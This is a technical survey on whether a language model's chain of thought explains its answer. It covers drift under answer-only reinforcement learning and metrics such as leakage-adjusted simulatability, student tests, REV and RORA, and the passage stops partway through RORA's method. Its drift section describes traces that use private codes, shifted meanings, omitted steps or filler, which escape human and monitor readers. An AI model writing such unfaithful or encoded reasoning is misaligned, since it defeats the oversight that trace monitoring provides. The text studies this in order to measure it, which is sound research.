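# Measuring whether a drifted reasoning trace still explains a model's output

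## What it means for a trace to explain an output

Large language models often write out some working before they answer a question. Asked how many pens Mia has left if she buys 4 boxes of 12 and gives away 9, a model might write "4 boxes of 12 is 48, and 48 less 9 is 39" and then answer 39. This working is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Users read traces to see where an answer came from, and safety researchers read them for signs that a model is about to do something harmful. Both groups assume that the trace is related to the answer.

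One can test part of that assumption by giving the trace to a person or another model and asking what the original model answered. If the trace explains the answer, it should help them identify it. Researchers developed this test for classifiers that pick a label from a short list and justify it in a sentence. It has a new use now that developers train models only on the correctness of their final answers, because such training does nothing in particular to keep traces readable.

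Some notation will be useful. The model under study is the target model. It receives a question $x$, writes a trace $z$ and gives an answer $\hat{y}$. The hat keeps the model's answer apart from the correct answer, $y$, since the two may differ. The reader is whoever tries to predict $\hat{y}$. (Papers variously call the reader a simulator, listener, student, scorer or predictor, and older work on classifiers calls the text a rationale or an explanation.)

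### Why rewarding answers leaves the trace free

The training method at issue is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models relied on a reward model, a separate network trained to score text roughly as people would. RLVR replaces it with a program that checks the answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) analyses the simplest version, in which the target model gets a question and writes a trace and an answer. The reward is 1 if $\hat{y} = y$ and 0 if not, regardless of the trace. Training then makes rewarded outputs more likely.

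For a question with correct answer $y$, the expected reward is just the probability that the model gives that answer, summed over all the traces it might write first:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $\pi(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes trace $z$, and $\pi(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that it then answers correctly. Suppose the model swapped the words "plus" and "times" throughout its traces, and multiplied whenever it read "plus". Each old trace would have a counterpart with the two words swapped, equally probable and equally likely to end in the right answer, so the sum would be the same. The reward therefore favours neither plain English nor a private code. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) compares traces in this respect to activations, the network's internal numbers, because training shapes both only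 through what they contribute to a rewarded answer.

A trace with this much freedom in its wording may still help the model produce its output. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) offers an analogy. You are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, and your memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would probably write down intermediate results but not every calculation behind them, and you might use abbreviations or apparent gibberish that you knew how to decode on the next round. An outsider could easily misread the board. A language model is in much the same position, because it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and carries nothing forward that it could not recompute from the text so far.

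Traces start out readable because the model learns during pretraining to predict enormous amounts of human writing. Korbak and colleagues call the result a "natural language prior". Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, explain that this prior should carry over to traces because a model predicts human writing best by using words with the meanings people give them. They expect the prior to weaken as other incentives grow, though they judge that reasoning training has so far shaped traces less than pretraining has. There are already signs of weakening in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with no constraint on the content of its reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, report that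 its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

### Four kinds of drift

Drift is a change during training that makes a trace differ from ordinary human reasoning text in its wording, in what its words mean, or in what it leaves out. Sullivan and Koller define it formally as a statistical divergence from human language. We separate four kinds of drift because they affect readers in quite different ways. Below is an invented trace of each kind for the pen question, which the target model answers with 39 every time.

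- Odd wording: "box four twelve go 48, off nine, land 39."
- Words that change meaning: "4 plus 12 makes 48, and 48 over 9 leaves 39."
- Missing steps: "There are 4 boxes, so 39."
- The answer named early, with filler around it: "It is 39. Let me go through this carefully. Yes, 39 seems right."

Odd wording is the easiest kind of drift to notice and, in mild forms, perhaps the least serious, because the arithmetic is all there and a patient reader will recover it. In extreme cases, a reader may be unable to recover the reasoning. Sullivan and Koller reproduce internal reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5, uncovered during an evaluation by the research group METR, that contains fragments like "Ear illusions."

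Shifted meanings are harder to notice, since the text may look normal. Sullivan and Koller print a trace in which a small model trained with RLVR uses the cost of a dog to mean the cost of grooming it. Numerals can shift in meaning too. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, by working out each number from the ones it has already written. The program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads, so that its record would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It would still work correctly, but anyone who read the record literally would be wrong about every entry.

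A trace can omit steps even when it isn't written in code. In the ordinary version of the sequence, the program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute 42, but the trace doesn't show the multiplications and additions that produced those numbers. A program could also compute two numbers at a time and write down only the later one. Some training choices may encourage such omissions. Korbak and colleagues note that penalizing trace length might lead a model to cut important steps.

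An answer that appears early in a trace is a problem for any test based on prediction. The reader will predict 39 every time, even though the filler contains nothing about boxes or pens.

### What the reader sees

A reader can have the question, the trace, or both. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, use all three conditions. They score the reader by agreement: a prediction counts as right if it matches $\hat{y}$, whether or not $\hat{y}$ is correct. In the notation used here, the accuracy over $N$ questions of a reader who has both texts is

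$$\mathrm{Acc}(\hat{y} \mid x, z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, z_i]$$

where the term inside the sum is 1 if the reader, given question $x_i$ and trace $z_i$, names the target model's answer, and 0 otherwise.

When the target model makes a mistake, a reader's answer can't both match the model's and be correct. Suppose the model adds the 9 pens where it should subtract them, writes "48, and 9 more is 57", and answers 57. A reader who answers 39 fails the test, even though 39 is correct. Mistakes like this are probably the most informative cases, because a competent reader is unlikely to get 57 from the question alone.

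That is also why the question-only condition matters. Most adults could predict 39 without any trace, so their success with the trace in hand would be no credit to it. The usual remedy is to subtract this input-only baseline:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\hat{y} \mid x, z) - \mathrm{Acc}(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

If a reader matches the target model's answers on 70 of 100 questions without the traces and on 90 with them, the traces raise that reader's score by 20 points. A weaker reader might gain more from the same traces, or might not be able to follow them. A reader who already scored 99 could gain at most one point. The gain therefore depends on both the traces and the reader.

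Removing the question tests for label leakage, where the text states or hints at the answer. Somebody who has never seen the pen question can still get 39 from "It is 39. Let me go through this carefully." But they can also get 39 from the honest working, because it ends in 39 too. Hase and colleagues therefore use the trace-alone result to sort the examples before computing a leakage-adjusted score, rather than counting leakage as a fault in itself. Deleting the final number from a trace does not solve the problem, because a reader can still work out 39 from "48 less 9".

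Some traces are informative only alongside the question. For example, the trace "Multiply the boxes by the pens in each, then take off the ones she gave away" contains no numbers, so a reader can't get the answer from it alone. A reader who is bad at word problems may not get the answer from the question alone either, but can work out that it is 39 when given both. This is the most desirable pattern because the help clearly comes from the content of the trace.

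### Predicting an answer and knowing where it came from

These tests measure simulatability, a term whose meaning has loosened over the years. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) called a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A small decision tree might meet this standard, but a large language model falls far short of it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed experiments that require less of the person. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, regardless of the true answer. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and have to work out what must change for the model to give a different one.

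Forward simulation made it possible to test models that no one could step through by hand. But the person now has to reproduce only the result, and may reach it through steps the model didn't use.

Predictability is distinct from legibility, plausibility and faithfulness. Legibility is how well a given reader can follow the trace, plausibility is how convincing people find it, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output.

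A trace can be legible without helping a reader predict the output. For example, "Mia is generous, and this problem needs some care" is clear but no help in guessing the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores legibility and coverage separately. A trace may earn full marks for legibility even if it is confused or uninformative about the output. Coverage measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the output. A complete derivation in a language the user does not speak would score high on coverage and very low on legibility.

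A plausible trace can mislead a reader about the output itself. For example, a model might argue convincingly for 39 and then answer 41. Hase and colleagues raise a related objection to the older practice of scoring explanations by their resemblance to human-written ones. If the correct label is A and the model chose B, a text defending A will tend to score better than one defending B, even though it doesn't explain the model's choice.

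In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) did much to popularise the contrast between plausible and faithful explanations. They took the terms from earlier work and argued that researchers kept conflating them. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that it doesn't depend on whether the model was correct or the explanation was faithful. Lipton had already warned that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people could, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

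Faithfulness and predictability can fail separately. Suppose the target model adds 10 to each result it writes down, but leaves numbers copied from the question unchanged. It works out 48 and then 39, writes "58, less 9 is 49", and answers 39. Subtracting 10 from each written result recovers the real steps, so the trace is faithful in its own code, but a reader who doesn't know the code predicts 49. In the opposite case, the trace is the textbook "48 less 9 is 39", but the network got 39 by adding the 36 pens in three full boxes to the 3 left in the fourth. This trace is legible, plausible and an excellent guide to the answer, but it doesn't describe how the model got there.

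Jacovi and Goldberg link simulation tests to the assumption, which they set out without necessarily endorsing, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. One direction seems safe: if following an explanation leads to a different answer from the model's, either the explanation is wrong or the reader misread it. Inferring faithfulness from successful prediction requires the other direction, that the same predictions imply the same reasoning, and this fails in the pens example. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes a parallel point about language models that account for human choices. A system could predict a choice from surface regularities and then attach a persuasive story to it, but neither the correct prediction nor the story's persuasiveness would be evidence that the story tracks why the person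 chose.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it will be wrong about some inputs. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs. One way to find out is to change the numbers in the problem. If Mia gives away 15 pens, more than a whole box, the written method still gives 33. But if the network counts three full boxes and then adds what is left of the fourth, its method does not cover this case. It might well give a different answer, and a reader who trusted the trace would then be wrong to predict 33.

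## The first leakage-adjusted score, and explanations trained to raise it

A reader can predict a model's answers almost perfectly even when the explanations aren't especially good. Hase and colleagues used two sets of questions for which people had already written explanations. In SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. CommonsenseQA contains everyday questions with, in the version they used, three answer choices. Given the SNLI questions and one model's explanations, a reader predicted that model's answers 99.97% of the time. Given human explanations instead, the reader predicted the labels people had chosen 98.36% of the time, but this difference isn't enough to conclude that the model explains itself better than people do.

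Part of the reader's success comes from the question, and much of the rest comes from label leakage, where the explanation reveals the answer. Hase and colleagues estimate that this happens in about 85% of human explanations on CommonsenseQA and 97% on SNLI. Dropping every leaking item would have removed most of their data, including many good explanations, so their leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score keeps the leaking items but averages them separately.

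### How the score works

The reader predicts the model's answer to each item under all three conditions, and its prediction from the explanation alone sorts the items. With $z_i$ for the explanation, the leakage indicator is

$$k_i = \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid z_i]$$

which is 1 if the reader gets the model's answer from the explanation alone and 0 if not. Let $n_1$ be the number of leaking items and $n_0$ the number of non-leaking ones. Then

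$$\mathrm{LAS}_0 = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,k_i=0}\big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, z_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\big)$$

$$\mathrm{LAS}_1 = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,k_i=1}\big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, z_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\big)$$

$$\mathrm{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{LAS}_0 + \mathrm{LAS}_1)$$

Each item contributes 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. In one CommonsenseQA item, the question is when people buy more products, and the human answer is "economic boom". The full human explanation is "being able to use", which is the wording of a different answer choice. The reader predicted the answer correctly without this explanation but incorrectly with it, so the item scores −1.

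The split rests on a causal argument. Whether the reader succeeds depends on the question, the content of the explanation, and whether the explanation gives away the answer. Comparing items with the same leakage status should remove the third influence and leave the effect of the content. This depends on how well $k_i$ measures leakage, and $k_i$ is rather crude. A reader who guesses among three answers will be right about a third of the time, so some explanations with no information will count as leaking. Hase and colleagues also tried a finer measure. They rescaled the reader's probabilities to match how often it was right, then sorted the items into between 2 and 100 groups. LAS typically changed by less than a point.

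The reader is T5-Base, a pretrained language model with 220 million parameters. Hase and colleagues train it to predict the target model's answers, randomly removing either the question or the explanation from some inputs. Without this step, the reader relied too heavily on explanations and, given only a question, did worse than a model trained on questions alone. Such a weak baseline inflates the gain from explanations. If a reader gets 60 of 100 questions right without explanations but could have learned to get 75, then 15 points of any apparent gain come from poor training.

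They tuned the weight given to each kind of input. For SNLI they settled on 40% for the question and explanation together, 40% for the question alone and 20% for the explanation alone. For CommonsenseQA they gave 50% to each of the first two and none to the explanation alone. The leakage indicator for CommonsenseQA therefore depends on a reader that had no practice at predicting the output from the explanation alone, so it probably misses some leaks.

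### A hundred items, and then two

Suppose a reader produces these results on 100 invented items:

| Items | Number | Right with explanation | Right without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 80 | 64 | 16/80 = +20 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 10 | 14 | −4/20 = −20 points |
| All | 100 | 90 | 78 | +12 points |

Raw accuracy is 90% and the raw gain is 12 points, but LAS is zero because it weights the two groups equally, and their gains of +20 and −20 average to zero. The raw gain weights each group by its size, so it mostly reflects the leaking items.

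Both numbers are valid. The 12 points measure how much these explanations help on the actual mix of items. LAS is closer to what the gain would be if exactly half the explanations leaked, which guards against crediting a model for leaking a lot. But a LAS of zero could also come from explanations that never change a prediction. Here the explanations help on most items and mislead the reader on a few, which we can see only by looking at the two averages separately.

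Equal weighting also makes the score unstable when one group is small. Suppose 98 items leak and 2 do not. Changing one prediction in the small group moves $\mathrm{LAS}_0$ by 50 points and LAS by 25. The same change among the 98 leaking items moves LAS by about half a point. If all 100 items leak, $n_0$ is zero and LAS is undefined.

The problem persists in real datasets, which are larger. If 97% of human explanations leak on SNLI's 9,824 test items, the roughly 300 items that don't leak determine half the score, and each counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. Scores are very uncertain for models whose explanations leak even more. Hase and colleagues report a LAS of 2.70 ± 8.59 (95% confidence interval) for one model on SNLI's development set.

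### Scores for people and for four kinds of model

The four model types differ in two ways. A *reasoning* model writes its explanation from the question alone, while a *rationalising* model writes an explanation for a given answer. In a *multi-task* design, one network learns both to answer and to explain. In a *serial* design, the explanation becomes input to a second network that chooses the answer. The serial rationalising model writes one explanation for each possible answer, and the second network then picks among the answers. The serial reasoning model is closest to a modern reasoning model because it writes a single text and then answers with that text as input.

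| Explanations | LAS, SNLI | Reader accuracy, SNLI | LAS, CommonsenseQA | Reader accuracy, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 | 98.36% | 14.73 | 90.11% |
| Multi-task reasoning | −15.83 | 93.72% | −7.07 | 81.05% |
| Multi-task rationalising | 4.34 | 99.97% | −1.31 | 92.31% |
| Serial reasoning | 0.55 | 93.87% | 3.76 | 82.21% |
| Serial rationalising | 6.74 | 99.84% | 10.32 | 88.53% |

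Raw accuracy and LAS disagree most on CommonsenseQA. Explanations from the multi-task rationalising model give the highest reader accuracy there, above human explanations, but the model's LAS is slightly negative. Hase and colleagues attribute the multi-task reasoning model's very low scores to its non-leaking explanations, which tend to mislead the reader. The serial reasoning model's explanations tend to leak on questions where the reader could already guess the answer, which leaves them little room to improve the reader's accuracy.

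The paper describes the serial rationalising model as roughly matching human explanations. That is a fair reading of these figures, but they depend a good deal on the random seed and the reader. Retraining every network with two other seeds gave the human explanations scores of 1.68 and 5.34 on SNLI, and gave the multi-task reasoning model −5.55 and −4.66 instead of −15.83. With RoBERTa-Large, another pretrained model, as the reader, the score for human SNLI explanations fell to −1.09, with an interval that includes zero. The human advantage on CommonsenseQA is more stable, at 14.73, 15.46 and 16.16 across the three seeds.

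### Checking the score against people

LAS uses T5 as a stand-in for a human reader, so three of the researchers did T5's task themselves on 600 items. The items mixed human explanations with those of the serial rationalising model. Each item needed three predictions, for 1,800 in total, and nobody saw the same item in more than one condition. The researchers' leakage judgements correlated fairly well with T5's (Spearman's rank correlation of 0.53). For the item-level LAS values of −1, 0 and 1, the correlation was only 0.29.

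T5 and the human readers mostly disagree in one direction. T5 classed 214 of the 600 items as non-leaking, but the researchers could get the answer from the explanation alone in 87 of these. That is a large share of a group that always has half the weight in LAS, even though it usually has fewer items. The explanation corrected T5's prediction on 159 items, but on 104 of these it made no difference to the human reader, often because the person could answer from the question alone. A person's LAS will therefore tend to be closer to zero than T5's.

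Hase and colleagues also found that people were better at predicting people's answers and models were better at predicting models' answers. The difference in accuracy averaged 12.83 percentage points. Practice may explain some of the model's advantage, since T5 had trained on the target model's answers and explanations while the researchers had no training period, but it can't explain why people did better on human answers. The difference matters for drift because a reader trained on one model's explanations could learn that model's peculiar use of words, and LAS would then rise without the text becoming any clearer to a person.

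Crowd workers also rated explanations from one to five according to how well each showed why someone had picked an answer. Hase and colleagues kept 902 responses after removing careless raters. The ratings had no clear relationship with LAS and were most closely related to leakage. In a regression, an explanation that gave away the answer scored 0.21 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 higher on SNLI. People may like explanations that end in a clear answer. If so, a developer who trained a model on such ratings would be rewarding leakage, whether or not the explanations helped anyone follow the model's reasoning.

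### Training the writer and the reader together

Given a score, one can try to train a model to raise it. Hase and colleagues set this up as a cooperative game between a multi-task model, which answers and explains, and a T5 reader, which learns to predict those answers. Both do well when the reader predicts correctly. The reader influences only the multi-task model's explanations, so that model can't do better by switching to answers that are easier to guess.

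The obvious way to win is to write the answer in the explanation, so the objective includes a penalty for leakage. For $N$ items, the explanation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{exp} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\alpha \log p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, z_i) - (1-\alpha)\log p(\hat{y}_i \mid z_i)\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability the reader assigns to the model's answer. The first term favours explanations that work together with the question. The second counts against explanations that work without it, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The full training loss adds two ordinary terms, one for answering correctly and one for imitating human explanations.

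There is a technical obstacle. The model writes by choosing the most probable token at each step, and a small change in its parameters usually leaves that choice the same. Gradient descent, which relies on small changes having small effects, gets no signal through it. Hase and colleagues tried two ways around this:

- In the first, an approximate form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the model picks tokens as usual when it writes. When the training program computes gradients, it replaces each hard choice with a softmax, a smooth weighting over all the possible tokens.
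- The second is REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which needs no gradient through the text. It gives each explanation a reward $r_i = \alpha\,p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, z_i) - (1-\alpha)\,p(\hat{y}_i \mid z_i)$ and makes explanations with higher rewards more probable.

Suppose a CommonsenseQA item has three choices, $\alpha = 0.8$ (the value used in the paper), and the reader gives the model's answer a probability of 0.6 from the question alone. Pure filler then scores $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3}$, or about 0.41. An explanation that states the answer scores $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, and one that makes the answer certain only when read with the question scores about 0.73. The penalty therefore ranks leaking below the best kind of explanation but above filler, so a model that can't yet write the best kind still gains by leaking.

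The effects on LAS were small or erratic:

| Model and dataset | Ordinary training | Approximate SGD | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task reasoning, SNLI | −15.83 | −10.08 | −10.80 |
| Multi-task rationalising, SNLI | 4.34 | 3.03 | −0.61 |
| Multi-task reasoning, CommonsenseQA | −7.07 | −6.32 | −5.04 |
| Multi-task rationalising, CommonsenseQA | −1.31 | 3.08 | −9.15 |

Of the four changes under approximate SGD, only the improvement from −15.83 to −10.08 was statistically significant. Even that is doubtful evidence that the game works, because the two other seeds of the same model had scored about −5 under ordinary training, so changing the seed alone raised the score more than the game did. At −10.08, the explanations still hurt the reader on balance. REINFORCE was unstable in training, and Hase and colleagues advise caution about its results.

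With the penalty, approximate SGD cut the rationalising model's leakage on CommonsenseQA from 85.58% to 75.21%. LAS rose by 4.39 points, though not significantly, and the reader's raw accuracy fell by 4.63 points, as one would expect if the model gave away fewer answers.

The training also reduced the explanations' word overlap with human explanations, as measured by BLEU, in all eight runs. The largest drop, from 19.41 to 9.83, came from REINFORCE on SNLI, where imitation of human explanations had only 2.5% of the weight in the loss and the reader's reward had 95%. Lower overlap isn't necessarily bad, since LAS and BLEU were uncorrelated to begin with. But Hase and colleagues suspect that this kind of training may widen the gap between human and model readers. Their check with human readers didn't include explanations from the game, so it can't show whether that happened. In *Counterfactual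 Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) return to training against a reader, this time with changed questions.

### Testing the student without the explanations

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, doubt that averaging over two groups solves the leakage problem. They point out that LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks, and that if all but one of the explanations leak trivially, the score will be high when it should be low.

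The second claim needs a qualification, because the score isn't always high. Suppose 100 explanations simply state the answer and one does not, and the reader gets 70 of the 100 right from the question alone. Given the stated answers, the reader gets all 100 right, so $\mathrm{LAS}_1$ is 30 points. LAS is then 65 if the one remaining explanation helps, 15 if it makes no difference and −35 if it misleads. The underlying complaint still holds, since explanations with no content beyond the answer earn a positive $\mathrm{LAS}_1$ whenever the reader makes mistakes without them.

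*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) found something like this in practice, using a version of SNLI in which an image replaces the first sentence. When the explanation writer had the image, the sentence and the label, its explanations had a LAS of 4.7 points. When it had only the label, LAS rose to 6.8 points. An explanation written without seeing the image or the sentence can hardly describe how a model judged them. The gap is small and might be noise, but a sound measure should have scored the label-only explanations well below the others. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) also found high LAS scores for vacuous rationales, a weakness that its own score and the later *RORA* (2024) aim to correct. LAS has stayed in use, for example in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language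 Models?* (2024).

Pruthi and colleagues propose removing the explanations before the test. They compare the target model to a graduate admissions committee, and the reader to an applicant who studies past decisions to predict future ones. Good explanations of past decisions should help the applicant predict decisions on new applications, which have no explanations yet, while an explanation like "We received far too many applications" would not help.

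In the formal version, one student model trains on pairs of questions and target-model answers, $(x, \hat{y})$. A second student trains on the same pairs plus explanations, $(x, z, \hat{y})$. Both then predict the target model's answers to new questions without any explanations. If $f_T$ is the target model and $f_S$ a student, the student's accuracy is

$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\big]$$

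and the value of the explanations is the second student's accuracy minus the first's. Leaking gains nothing here. During training the student already has the answer, and during the test there is no explanation to leak it.

Pruthi and colleagues' main experiments use movie reviews. The target model labels each review positive or negative, and the explanation is a set of highlighted words, usually a tenth of the review. One method trains the student to place its attention (the weights it puts on different words) on the highlights, and the other trains it to predict the highlights as an extra task. As a trap, they included a trivial code that highlights the first tenth of a positive review and the second tenth of a negative one. Anyone who knew the code could read every label from the highlights.

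The trivial code mostly failed to help students match the target model, as it should. With 1,000 reviews and the attention method, a student based on the language model BERT matched the target model on 91.5% of new reviews without explanations and 82.8% with the trivial code. Highlights taken from the target model's own attention raised the match to 93.9%. The results were less clear for a weaker recurrent network trained on 4,000 reviews with the extra task. It reached 71.1% without explanations, 75.8% with random highlights, 77.4% with the trivial code and 78.1% with the attention highlights. Most of the gain from attention highlights can't be due to the quality of the explanation, because random highlights produced a gain about two-thirds as large. Random highlights would therefore be a safer baseline than no highlights.

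In a smaller version of the test with people, attention highlights didn't help. Thirty crowd workers each read 60 reviews, 40 of them with highlights, and guessed the model's label for the other 20. Average accuracy was 69% for those who had seen attention highlights and 75% for those who had seen random ones, but the difference was not significant.

The student test also can't assess individual reasoning traces, because it scores a whole collection of explanations by how much they help a student predict future answers. A trace that explained one unusual answer very well but taught the student nothing general would get no credit, and the test can't identify which trace in a collection is misleading. LAS at least produces a value for each item, even if that value is noisy.

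Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, applied the student test to three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer was the only kind of explanation that consistently improved the student. They also showed the explanations to GPT-5-mini, which acted as a reader. Explanations that quoted an influential sentence from the passage raised its exact-match accuracy by 10 to 17 points, but these gains often didn't carry over to the student. A likely reason is that GPT-5-mini's prompt left out the passage, so the quoted sentence supplied facts it otherwise lacked, while the student already had the passage.

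*Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) optimises explanations for the student test. It alternates between training a student with the current explanations and adjusting the explainer according to how well the student predicts the target model without explanations. The target model stays fixed. On movie reviews with 1,000 training examples, students matched the target model 83.44% of the time when trained without explanations, 85.72% with the best existing method and 92.56% with the optimised explanations. The optimised highlights also agreed better with the words people had marked as important.

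This gain is much larger than the one in the 2020 game, and the explanations did not become less plausible. But the explainer had very little room to invent a code, far less than a model that writes free text. Training could adjust only how it weighted the target model's 48 attention heads, the components that spread attention over the words, and the weights were the same for every review.

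## Rationales that only restate the answer

The student test deals with leakage by taking the explanations away. *RORA* leaves them in place and trains the reader to disregard whatever gives the answer away. The paper's main test uses StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each take several facts to answer, together with the facts that people listed for them. One question is whether Chuck Norris, the American actor, could ride a horse. The researchers compared four texts for each question:

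- Facts: "Chuck Norris is a person. Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses."
- Facts and answer: the same three sentences, followed by "The answer is True."
- Vacuous rationale: "Chuck Norris could ride a horse."
- Answer alone: "The answer is True."

A vacuous rationale only combines the question and the answer into a statement. A sound measure should give the first two texts similar scores, since they contain the same reasons, and should score both well above the other two.

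Measuring accuracy gives nearly the opposite result. Rationale Quality (RQ), a 2020 measure, is the reader's gain over the input-only baseline when its predictions are checked against the correct answer, $y$, instead of the target model's answer, $\hat{y}$. The facts raised accuracy by 13.8 points, the vacuous rationale by 37.6 and the bare answer by 40.6. If the reader was always right once it had the answer, it was right about 59% of the time without any rationale and 73% of the time with the facts. LAS also scores the vacuous rationales higher than the facts, and it is undefined for the two sets that state the answer, because every item in them leaks.

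The other StrategyQA scores below also use the correct answer, so they measure how well a text supports that answer. Measuring whether a trace explains a model's output would require using that output, $\hat{y}$, instead.

### Information that a particular reader can use

Accuracy changes only when a rationale tips the reader from one answer to another. Conditional $\mathcal{V}$-information, which underlies both REV and RORA, also registers changes in the reader's confidence. It starts from surprise, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the reader gave to the answer that turned out to be right. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a class of readers, such as all the models one could get by training T5-Base. The uncertainty that remains after reading the question is the lowest average surprise that any reader in the class can achieve:

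$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

The information in the rationale is the further drop in uncertainty when the reader has it as well:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, Z)$$

Suppose a reader gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on each of two yes-or-no questions. A rationale raises this to 0.9 on the first question and lowers it to 0.55 on the second. With natural logarithms, the gains in log-probability are $\ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41$ and $\ln(0.55/0.6) = -0.09$, which average to 0.16. Accuracy hasn't changed, because the reader favoured the right answer throughout.

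As with accuracy, the result depends on the reader. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of an encrypted text, which may determine the answer completely but contains no usable information for a reader who can't decrypt it. A low score for a drifted trace could therefore mean that the trace has little to do with the answer, or only that these readers can't follow it.

Conditional $\mathcal{V}$-information does not correct for leakage by itself. On StrategyQA, the facts supporting the answer score 0.121, while the bare answer scores 0.673, more than five times as much. Assuming the paper uses natural logarithms, complete uncertainty between two answers is $\ln 2$, or 0.693, so the bare answer removes almost all the uncertainty.

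### REV: information beyond a vacuous rationale

Chen and colleagues designed REV to withhold credit for restating the answer. They train two readers. One sees only a vacuous rationale $b$, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator", and the other sees $b$ together with the rationale under test. If $g'$ is the first reader and $g$ the second, then

$$\mathrm{REV}(x, y, z) = -\log g'[b](y) + \log g[z, b](y)$$

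A score above zero means the rationale supports the answer and adds something to $b$. A score near zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score usually means it supports a different answer.

This worked reasonably well on ECQA, a set of human explanations for CommonsenseQA's five-choice questions. REV gave vacuous rationales low scores, while LAS and RQ gave them high ones. Chen and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate four kinds of rationale on 230 questions. REV ranked them in the same order as the workers did, but LAS and RQ reversed the bottom two.

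REV fails on StrategyQA because the vacuous rationale already gives away the answer. "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" tells the reader that the answer is yes, which leaves very little uncertainty for a good explanation to remove. The bare answer scored 0.147 and the facts scored −0.038. The vacuous rationale had probably left only about 0.15 of uncertainty, in which case even a perfect explanation could not have scored much higher. The facts seem to have slightly lowered the reader's confidence in the answer.

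REV still ranks the texts sensibly when *RORA*'s researchers apply it to ECQA. They attribute this to the fact that REV's readers never see the question. When the choices differ from one question to the next, a rationale on its own may not settle which of them is the answer. But human judges do see the question, so the researchers tried an adjusted REV that supplies it:

$$\mathrm{REV}'(z) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(X, Z \to Y \mid B)$$

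where $B$ is the vacuous rationale. Simply restating the question then scored 0.436. The likely reason is that the question and the vacuous rationale reveal together what neither reveals alone. A reader who has the mushroom sentence and the list of choices only needs to look for the choice that appears in the sentence.

### RORA: training a reader to ignore the leak

RORA measures how much information a rationale adds beyond the question, rather than beyond a vacuous rationale, and tries to keep the reader from using the leaked answer. It has four steps.

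1. Find the leaking words. FastText, a very small text classifier, learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. A technique called integrated gradients then estimates how much each word contributed to the prediction. The researchers average the contributions over the whole dataset and flag every word above a threshold. They want a weak model here because it can learn that the word "True" goes with the answer True, but probably can't reason from facts about horses.

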